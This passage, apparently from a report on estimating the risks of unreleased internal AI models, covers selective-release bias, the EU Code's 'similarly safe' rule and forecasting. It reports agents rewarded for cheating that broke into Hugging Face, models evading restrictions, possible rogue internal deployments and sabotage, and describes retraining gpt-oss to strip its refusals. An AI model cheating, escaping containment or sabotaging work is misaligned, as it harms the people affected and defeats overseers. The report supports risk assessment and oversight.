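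A relation measured on released models holds for unreleased ones only if new training methods haven't changed it. An outsider who had linked risk to compute using models from before September 2024 would have rated GPT-5 as less dangerous than GPT-4.5 because GPT-5 used less compute, even though new reasoning training had made it more capable. Developers try new methods on internal models first, so an old relation is most likely to fail for these models.

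### Transportability and surrogate endpoints

Statisticians and medical researchers have worked on similar problems for decades. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers can apply a causal effect measured in an experiment to a population they can't experiment on. They call this transportability. They complain that earlier work mostly lists threats (things that could go wrong) and rarely states the assumptions that would make a transfer valid. They think this is partly because listing threats looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

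Their method is to write down what causes what. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and of background factors, and leaving a variable out of a function is a claim that it has no direct effect. Pearl and Bareinboim don't discuss AI models, and applying their method to release decisions is an extension made here. The simplest version has two equations:

$$r = f_R(c, u_R), \qquad h = f_H(c, u_H)$$

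Here *c* is capability, *r* is whether the developer releases the model, *h* is how harmfully the model behaves, and $u_R$ and $u_H$ are all the other factors that affect release and behaviour, respectively. If $u_R$ and $u_H$ are independent of capability and of each other, the transfer assumption holds for models of equal capability. This condition is met when a company bases its release decisions on capability, prices and competitors, but not when it withholds models that fail a private safety test, because the test result makes release depend on $u_H$.

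An outsider can't tell from the equations which kind of company they are dealing with, and needs to know how the company makes its decisions. Pearl and Bareinboim also warn that nothing transfers if the new setting may differ from the old one in arbitrary ways, so an outsider must rule out some differences to have any basis for an estimate.

Medicine offers a second way to think about proxies. A drug trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when this is valid. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give the main one in terms of the hazard $\lambda_T$, the rate at which the outcome *T* (such as a stroke) occurs at time *t*:

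$$\lambda_T(t \mid S, Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S)$$

*S* is the surrogate's history up to time $t$ and *Z* is the treatment. Once doctors know a patient's blood pressure, they should learn nothing more about the risk of a stroke from knowing which drug the patient took. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so $\lambda_T(t \mid S)$ must differ from $\lambda_T(t)$. Many measurements meet this weaker requirement but fail the main one.

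Prentice's main criterion becomes the transfer assumption if release status replaces the treatment, the proxies replace the surrogate, and harm replaces the stroke. This analogy, too, is this report's own and not Prentice's. It has an important flaw because a trial assigns treatments at random, while developers choose which models to release.

The analogy is closer if the "treatment" is a change in training. When Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B to curb its worst tendencies, it failed less often but its benchmark average barely changed, so in this case the average was a bad surrogate for misbehaviour.

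Few medical surrogates meet Prentice's standard either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. Later methods estimate how good a surrogate is instead of passing or failing it. They examine whether patients with a better surrogate value have better outcomes, and separately whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. NICE, the British body that assesses treatments, warns in its guidance that an association between individual patients is not enough, especially if it comes from a single trial.

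The same warning applies to AI. The correlation that Huang and colleagues found between their risk score and models' failure rates resembles an association between patients. An outsider judging a new internal model needs evidence closer to a comparison between treatments, showing whether misbehaviour changes by a predictable amount when a developer changes its training and the proxy rises.

Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that lets researchers conclude that the treatment also improves the outcome. The AI equivalent, which could be useful here, would be the smallest rise in the ECI that reliably indicates higher risk. Estimating it would require running the same behavioural tests on many pairs of models, one from before and one from after a change in training.

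### How selective release hides risk

An invented example shows how much damage an unmeasured factor can do. Suppose a company has trained six models, two at each of three capability levels. A model's misbehaviour score is

$$h = \frac{c - 130}{10} \pm 1$$

so one model at each level behaves better than average for its capability and the other behaves worse. The company measures misbehaviour privately and releases only the models that score 2 or less. Outsiders can test those four models, and they fit a straight line to the results.

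| Capability | Better-behaved model | Worse-behaved model | Average of both | Prediction from released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0, released | 2, released | 1 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 1, released | 3, withheld | 2 | 1.4 |
| 160 | 2, released | 4, withheld | 3 | 1.8 |

The line rises by 0.045 per capability point, less than half the true rate of 0.1. At a capability of 160 it predicts a score of about 1.8, but the withheld model scores 4. About 1.2 of the 2.2-point difference arises because the line is below the average for that capability, and the other 1.0 because the withheld model is worse than average.

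The bias doesn't depend on the odd assumption that models are always exactly one point better or worse than average. If *f*(*c*) is the average misbehaviour at capability *c*, *u* is a model's departure from that average, and the company releases models that score at most *k*, then the average among released models is

$$E[h \mid c, \text{released}] = f(c) + E[u \mid u \le k - f(c)]$$

The last term is negative, and it gets more negative as *f*(*c*) rises, because a highly capable model has to be unusually well behaved to pass. If *u* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, released models at the three capability levels average 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5, while withheld models average 2.5, 2.8 and 3.3. Testing more released models would make the estimated line more precise but would not remove this bias.

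Why a company withholds models matters more than how many it withholds. If the company had ignored misbehaviour when choosing which models to withhold, and had withheld both models with a capability of 160, the line through the other four would correctly predict an average score of 3 at that level. The outsider would be extrapolating, but from unbiased data.

Developers probably decide which models to release based partly on risk, given the safety worries that Mills reported among their staff. But a company can't withhold a model for misbehaviour that its tests have missed. Better safety testing before release therefore makes released models a worse guide to the withheld ones.

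### When companies withhold weak or costly models

Companies also shelve models that disappoint them, which biases estimates the other way. The same six scores can illustrate this if the first column is the capability an outsider would predict from training compute and the score measures how much harm the model could do. A model stronger than its compute suggests scores one point above average, and a weaker one scores one point below. The company releases only models that score at least 2, because customers wouldn't pay for the others.

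The released models then score 2 at the lowest level, 3 at the middle level, and 2 and 4 at the highest. A line fitted to these scores predicts 2.2 at the lowest level and 2.6 at the middle level, but the withheld models at those levels score 0 and 1. An outsider who knew only that a company had used a lot of compute on a secret model would overestimate its danger. GPT-4.5 may have been a real example of a high-compute model that fell short, at least in coding. OpenAI released it anyway, but another company might not have.

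If a company withholds a model because it is expensive to run, and the expense is unrelated to the model's behaviour, withholding it doesn't bias estimates of propensity. But staff will probably use the model less than customers use a cheap public one. With a tenth of the runs and the same propensity and safeguards, the expected number of incidents is also a tenth, so an outsider who assumes normal use will overestimate it tenfold. Adjusting for lower use could still understate the risk if the company saves the model for its most sensitive work.

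A company may also leave a model unreleased because it intended the model only for its own use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and not because the model is dangerous or weak. Selection is then less of a concern for an outsider than whether a general index measures the abilities the developer was aiming for.

### Estimating risk when the assumption is doubtful

Reweighting corrects for differences between the groups that the outsider can measure. Suppose a public model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 short tasks and 1 in 1,000 long ones, and customers use it for short tasks 95% of the time. Its overall rate is 1.45 per 10,000 tasks. If the company uses its internal model for long tasks 60% of the time, the outsider applies the same two rates to the new mix:

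$$0.4 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.6 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{6.4}{10{,}000}$$

The internal rate is 4.4 times as high, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind of task. The calculation requires a reasonable idea of the mix of tasks used internally, which developers seldom publish.

Reweighting can't correct for anything the outsider hasn't measured. In the selective-release example, the released models average 1 at a capability of 150 and 2 at 160. The company withheld one model at each level, so reweighting by capability predicts an average of 1.5 for the withheld models, but their real average is 3.5.

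Sensitivity analysis deals with unmeasured differences by asking how large they would have to be to change a decision. Let Γ be the odds of harm for an unreleased model divided by the odds for a released model with the same proxies. If $p_1$ is the risk for the released model, the risk for the unreleased one is

$$p_0 = \frac{\Gamma p_1}{1 - p_1 + \Gamma p_1}$$

If the released model's risk is 1%, the unreleased model's is 2% when Γ is 2 and about 9% when Γ is 10. A regulator who would intervene at a risk of 5% should do so if Γ is above 5.2. People can then debate the value of Γ, which is easier than discussing a general worry that unreleased models might be different.

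Existing studies do little to narrow the range for Γ. The extra training in the study by Huang and colleagues changed the odds of failure by a factor of about 1.4. The lowest and highest misalignment rates in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* differ by a factor of about 170 in odds, although those models also differed in other ways and the scenarios were designed to provoke misbehaviour. An outsider whose conclusion holds only for Γ below 2 is relying heavily on the transfer assumption.

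Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the unreleased models except that their scores fall within the scale. Suppose misbehaviour scores run from 0 to 5, and an outsider knows that a company has two models at a capability of 160 and has released the one that scores 2. The average for the pair must be between 1 and 3.5. If the outsider also assumes that the withheld model is no better behaved than the released one, the range narrows to between 2 and 3.5. Both ranges contain the true average of 3, whereas the fitted line gives 1.8.

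For the withheld model alone, however, the bounds are 0 and 5, which provide no information. A useful upper limit requires measuring how much harm a model could do if it behaved as badly as possible.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had often judged open-weight models by how reliably the published version refuses harmful requests. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model to comply, so the researchers retrained gpt-oss to try to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

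The researchers imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols that another model had inserted errors into. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and kept a harder set for the final test.

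Outsiders can underestimate a model's ability if they test only the released version. On a biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored below o3 on hacking puzzles, and in simulated networks every model failed completely unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological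 abilities available in open models but didn't significantly advance the frontier, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The argument applies a finding about o3 to gpt-oss, but it needs fewer assumptions than an ordinary comparison. Gpt-oss's normal behavior and the strength of its refusals don't matter, because the researchers removed the refusals before testing. They ran the same tests on both models, and gpt-oss mostly scored lower, so they had little need to extrapolate. The argument still depends on the tests covering what matters for risk. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only influence on risk, and that other differences, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune, could also matter.

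The measured worst case may also be too low. The training data contained no real unknown vulnerabilities, the tools were simple, and more pretraining on biology might have made the model more capable. A real attacker could do better than OpenAI's researchers, though few would have such good training methods. The comparison with other open models is cautious, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. The other models would probably have done better if they had been retrained too, and gpt-oss would have looked less exceptional.

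They also warn about comparing each new model only with existing ones, because several open releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

A worst-case test would suit an internal model well, but running it requires the model's weights or equivalent access. The next best option for people without that access is to retrain the strongest open-weight model. If the retrained model is dangerous, a more capable internal model probably could be too under the same training, but a harmless result is only weak evidence that a model several months ahead is safe.

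### The European rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulators have written a transfer assumption into official guidance. The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

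The chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
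- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
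- It scores no higher than the reference on all relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in characteristics such as design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

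The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If a model qualifies, independent evaluators don't need to test it for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

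The rule handles overlap well, because it applies a finding only to models that are no more capable than the reference model, or barely more. The Code is less clear about whether small increases can accumulate. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, which may exclude models that used the exemptions, but the Code doesn't say so. If a company could use each new model as the reference for the next, five increases of one ECI point each would put its latest model about four months of progress ahead of the original.

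Benchmark scores are largely comparable between the two models if the developer runs the benchmarks under the same conditions, but the benchmarks may not measure the right thing. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks the new European rules address. They developed a method for comparing 194,955 benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies on the EU's list. Saturated benchmarks would be a particularly bad choice, but the Code's requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should exclude most of them if the developer has better ones to use.

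Unmeasured behaviour is the rule's main weakness. A developer has to consider only the differences it knows about, and OpenAI did not discover that it had rewarded agents for cheating until after those agents had broken into Hugging Face. The example of Opus and Haiku has the same problem. A small model can be less capable than a large one and still behave worse, as in Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family. The Haiku and Sonnet models in *VirtualCrime* also differed widely in their propensity for harm. So the rule is more convincing for misuse, where a less capable model usually gives less help, than for harm a model causes by its own actions. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has proposed adding safety benchmarks to the capability triggers used to decide which models need scrutiny. This would help if the benchmarks measure behaviour well.

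New training methods pose a similar difficulty. The Code's list of relevant characteristics doesn't name them, though the list is open-ended and developers must describe their training in the report. A company that knows its new method could make a model more deceptive can't use the rule for that risk, but one that honestly doesn't foresee the effect still can.

The Code also treats older models generously. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting name OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. All three could serve as references without the assessment the Code requires of newer models. They would then be considered safe largely because nobody has found a good reason to think otherwise.

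Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including the reference model, is grounds for updating the new model's report. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. That is a long time for a model already in use, since a model can gain about seven ECI points in six months.

The developer must justify its use of the rule to the AI Office, but it doesn't have to publish a summary of the report for a model that qualifies. Outsiders may therefore never learn which reference model the developer chose or how close the two models' scores were.

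## How the estimates are tested

Analysts can test an estimate by comparing it with an independent measurement. In a backtest, they make the estimate using only data available at an earlier date, then compare it with what happened later. A forecast published in advance is better evidence, because anyone running a backtest already knows the result and may pick a method that happens to reproduce it. Researchers have run many such tests on benchmark scores, a few on real work, and almost none on harm.

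### Compute estimates and disclosed figures

Compute estimates are easy to check in principle, because the developer's records contain the true figure. Meta reported about 31 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model. From those chip-hours, the hardware formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation, 3.3 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 5.6 × 10²⁵ at 50%. So the formula works well when the analyst knows the number of chip-hours.

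For a closed model, the analyst has to guess the chip-hours. Testing that guess requires Epoch AI to publish an estimate before the developer discloses the true figure. Meta's figures don't provide such a test, and neither does comparing Epoch AI's database with developers' publications, since Epoch AI copies its figures from those publications where it can. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are still estimates, so outsiders don't know whether the true values are within the stated margins.

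Even ten later disclosures of compute would allow only a rough check. If Epoch AI's 90% intervals are accurate, there is about a 35% chance that all ten true figures would fall inside them. If the intervals are too narrow and contain the true figure only 70% of the time, there is still a 15% chance that at least nine of the ten would fall inside. Companies that disclose their compute are also likely to be the more open ones, whose models were easier to estimate.

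### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Capability forecasts are easier to score because results arrive every few weeks. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation from September 2024 was slightly too low. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) addresses the harder problem of predicting how well the best models will perform as agents. The researchers used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating (a score from head-to-head comparisons), then used that rating to predict its benchmark results. This method suits closed models, whose release dates are public even when their training compute isn't. The researchers suggested that accounting for run-time compute might make the forecasts more accurate.

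Human forecasters have made larger errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14%, and the result was 33%. That difference is equivalent to about 5 ECI points, or less than five months of progress, if the benchmark has the same slope as ARC-AGI, and about 14 points, or a year, if it has the same slope as WeirdML. Most participants in the institute's biorisk study also expected AI to match expert virologists later than it did.

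Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, included a curve on which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. That summer, METR measured GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. In a forum thread started by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, one commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would be eight times better within the year. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month.

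AI models then reached the four-hour horizon only a few months later than forecast. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, shows a version of METR's chart with Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. The forecast would have looked far less accurate if scored in August 2025 than if scored in spring 2026.

METR had also changed its set of tasks in between. METR (2026) cautioned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks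 in the new set that take a person about a working week.

This makes it harder to score the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's four-hour result comes from the older tasks. The forecasts could look better or worse depending on which set of tasks is used, so a forecast of a time horizon should name the version of the test.

Outsiders can occasionally compare the public trend with a company's internal measurements. The Russian outlet iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's public figure of 14 since late 2024. The periods differ, but if OpenAI's rate is correct, an outsider using 14 would underestimate a six-month lead by only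 1.2 points. The public trend was less accurate for Anthropic, where METR found an acceleration that was hard to see in released models alone.

### The randomised trial in biology

A high score on a biology benchmark matters for risk only if it means the model can help someone in a laboratory. The best test of this so far is the randomised trial whose result Parry and colleagues showed to their forecasters. It assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory work with or without AI. On the main endpoint, 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

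If the two groups were almost equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. A standard calculation from such small numbers gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the success rates, so AI might have cut the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripled it. A trial would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

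A statistical model using the individual tasks, where successes were more common, estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold. The interval around this estimate was also wide and included the possibility of no benefit. A modest gain is therefore most likely, but the trial is weak evidence for any particular size of gain.

The trial is still evidence against inferring practical help directly from a test score. It used models from mid-2025, after OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An outsider who treated the virology result as a measure of help for novices would probably have expected a much clearer effect. The test measures knowledge of laboratory problems, but a novice also has to describe the problem correctly and carry out the advice by hand.

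By late 2026 the models in the trial were well over a year old. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, the best public models would have gained roughly 20 ECI points since the trial's models. A small effect in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how much an internal model could help the same novices now, and even weaker evidence of how much it could help trained biologists, who can follow better advice.

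### Benchmark horizons and real work

There is more data on software agents, which also do worse on real work than on benchmarks. A benchmark task usually has a clear goal and an answer that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model in METR's original study passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered closer to real work.

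The kind of work matters even more than its messiness. METR (2026) reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models had poor visual perception. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* noted that in 2025 the best systems completed little more than 40% of a set of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73%, in a median time of under two minutes.

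The best data on real work come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks its researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. An update on 18 November extended the figures to October. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

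OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September analysis. If a fifth of the tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded on 46% of the others, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The figures exaggerate progress if researchers have learned to delegate what agents do well, but understate it if they now delegate harder problems of the same length.

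Naam compared OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google with the benchmark trend. He calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests and faulty tools. The time horizons he derived from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, and concluded that charts of benchmark horizons badly misrepresent what AI can do.

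He concedes that METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Dividing his ratios by ten would leave gaps of about fourfold and threefold. The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. His figures imply horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nine for OpenAI's, longer than the four hours on METR's chart for Mythos Preview. The newer models may well have improved that much, but the ratios depend on that assumption.

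Naam's choice of an 80% success rate is a bigger problem for his argument. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two success rates for each month into a rough time horizon, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks (their geometric midpoints).

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
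| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which fits Naam's finding. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time Faisal gives for METR's new tasks. The 80% values are also less reliable, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Real work probably includes some requests that no agent could satisfy, whatever their length, and these would keep the 80% horizon low however much the models improved.

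At 50% success, the gap in level is smaller too. If the working week for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and the specialists' advantage could account for much of the difference. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as a length of real work, but OpenAI's data don't show that real capability has stalled.

Averages over all kinds of work also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Judgement is even harder to test. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

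METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of changing tasks. METR randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. One easily scored task is a narrow basis for general claims, but repeating the design on messier tasks would show whether models with better benchmark scores give more useful help.

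The success rate that matters for a risk estimate depends on the harm. If an attacker can try 30 times without being caught, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 96%. An agent trying to stay hidden inside a company may be discovered after a single mistake. Naam's 80% horizon is a reasonable guide to the risk from the hidden agent, but it greatly understates the risk from the attacker who can keep trying.

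### Why harm is the hardest link to test

A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked within months. A forecast that an internal model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year is harder to test, because a year without a catastrophe is the likely outcome whether the chance is 0.01%, 1% or 10%.

Suppose the yearly probability of a harm is *p* and outsiders have observed *n* comparable model-years, meaning one model in use for one year. If the years are independent, the chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

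$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Model-years without the harm | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% takes about 300 model-years without an incident. With ten comparable internal models always in use, this would take 30 years, but new models replace old ones far too quickly for the ten to stay comparable that long. Running a million copies of one model adds little evidence, because the copies share the same weights and faults.

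Years without an incident provide some evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an outsider initially considers yearly risks of 1% and 5% equally likely. After 20 model-years without an incident, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 30%, but the outsider could still be badly wrong about the risk.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders would hear about the harm. If they learn of only a fraction *d* of events, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 20%, 300 model-years without a report would show only that the risk is below 5%.

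METR has used a lack of public reports as evidence about a model's risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automated research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field. That inference is sensible for a released model, since many people were using it and such an achievement would be hard to miss. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that an internal model hasn't sabotaged code, because the company may not have noticed or disclosed it.

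### Near misses and incidents

Engineers in other fields also have few disasters to study, so they count smaller failures, such as near misses. If a model causes *m* near misses a year and each has a probability *r* of turning into the harm in question, the yearly risk is roughly *m* × *r* when that product is small. With four near misses a year and a 1 in 200 chance for each, the yearly risk is about 2%.

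Near misses are common enough to count, so *m* can be estimated firmly from data long before a catastrophe happens, but *r* has to rest on judgment. For the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst would have to judge how close the agents came to doing something much worse, which depends on what they were trying to achieve and who might have stopped them. Experts could easily differ by a factor of ten on *r*, and their risk estimates would differ by the same factor.

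Reporting is also too uneven for a fair comparison between companies. Suppose one company reports eight incidents, which is 80% of its total, and another reports four, which is 20% of its total. The true numbers are 10 and 20, so the company that reported fewer incidents had twice as many. Outsiders rarely know these percentages. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did, and an incident with no outside victim might never have become public.

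Better monitoring raises the number of recorded incidents even if behaviour stays the same. OpenAI found earlier misconduct in its training runs only after it improved its monitors, so a chart of incidents by discovery date would have shown behaviour suddenly getting worse, when the decline had begun weeks before. Plotting incidents by the date they happened corrects the timing but still leaves out those the older monitors missed. To compare two periods, a company could run the same monitor over stored records from both.

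Incidents are more useful for refuting a claim than for measuring a risk. A single break-in shows that a company's isolation of its test environments can fail. It can also lend some support to an earlier warning, such as METR's in May 2026 that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. But METR hadn't given a probability, and "plausibly" would have been just as consistent with a summer without incidents. If METR had put the chance of such an event in 2026 at 20% or 60%, its estimate could at least have been scored alongside others.

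### What a test of the transfer assumption would need

To test the transfer assumption, an analyst would fit a relation to released models, for example between capability and how often a model tries to get around a restriction. The analyst would then publish a forecast for an unreleased model before an evaluator gets access to it. The forecast should specify the tasks, the token budget, the safeguards and the treatment of cheating, since a change in any of them could make a wrong forecast look right. The evaluator would run the tests and publish the result, whether or not it matched the forecast.

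The analyst should also exclude all of the tested developer's models from the fit. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so predicting the next Claude from earlier Claudes is easier than predicting the first model from a developer with an unfamiliar approach. Holding out whole developers shows how much of the accuracy depends on having data from the same developer's other models.

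With several unreleased models, the results would give an estimate of Γ, the factor by which the odds of misbehaviour exceed those for released models with the same proxies:

$$\ln \hat\Gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln\frac{q_i}{1-q_i} - \ln\frac{\hat q_i}{1-\hat q_i}\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the misbehaviour rate the evaluator measures for model *i*, and $\hat q_i$ is the forecast. If individual models typically differ from their forecasts by a factor of about 2.7 in odds, detecting a Γ of 2 with 80% probability takes about 16 unreleased models. The 2.7 is an invented but moderate figure. A handful of models would be enough to detect a Γ of 10. A test of behaviour is therefore feasible within a few years, though a test of catastrophic harm isn't. The behaviour test would not show whether more frequent misbehaviour in an evaluation means more harm in practice.

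The choice of models matters as much as their number. Forecasts registered before a public release are tested only on models that the company eventually considered fit to release, and the transfer assumption is most doubtful for models it never releases. Evaluators with access to internal models, as METR had at four companies in early 2026, could include those unreleased models. But if the company chooses which models to offer them, the sample is biased in the same way.

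Nobody appears to have published a test that meets all these conditions. Ho and colleagues checked their conversion from capability to time horizon on held-out models, but those models were public, and the researchers didn't hold out all the models from any one developer. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* comes closer in its timing, because it gave a clearly labelled estimate of Mythos's performance on METR's tasks before METR had published a result. It also argued that METR would need tasks of 16 hours to five days, without which a forecast for such a strong model is hard to score. Even a perfectly accurate estimate would have informed outsiders only about one model's capability, not its behaviour.

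## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement

An analyst can test the method on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used internally for six weeks before the company announced it. Several outside groups measured the model's abilities afterwards, so the analyst can compare their results with the estimate an outsider could have made by 6 April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public learned of it |
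|---|---|---|
| 29 January | METR publishes updated time horizons and doubling times | The same day |
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | The same day |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 7 April |
| March | METR tests an early version | 7 April; the result in May |
| 20 March | METR explains a correction to recent time horizons | The same day |
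| 26 March | A leak reveals the model, and Anthropic confirms it exists | The same day |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits access to selected partners | The same day |

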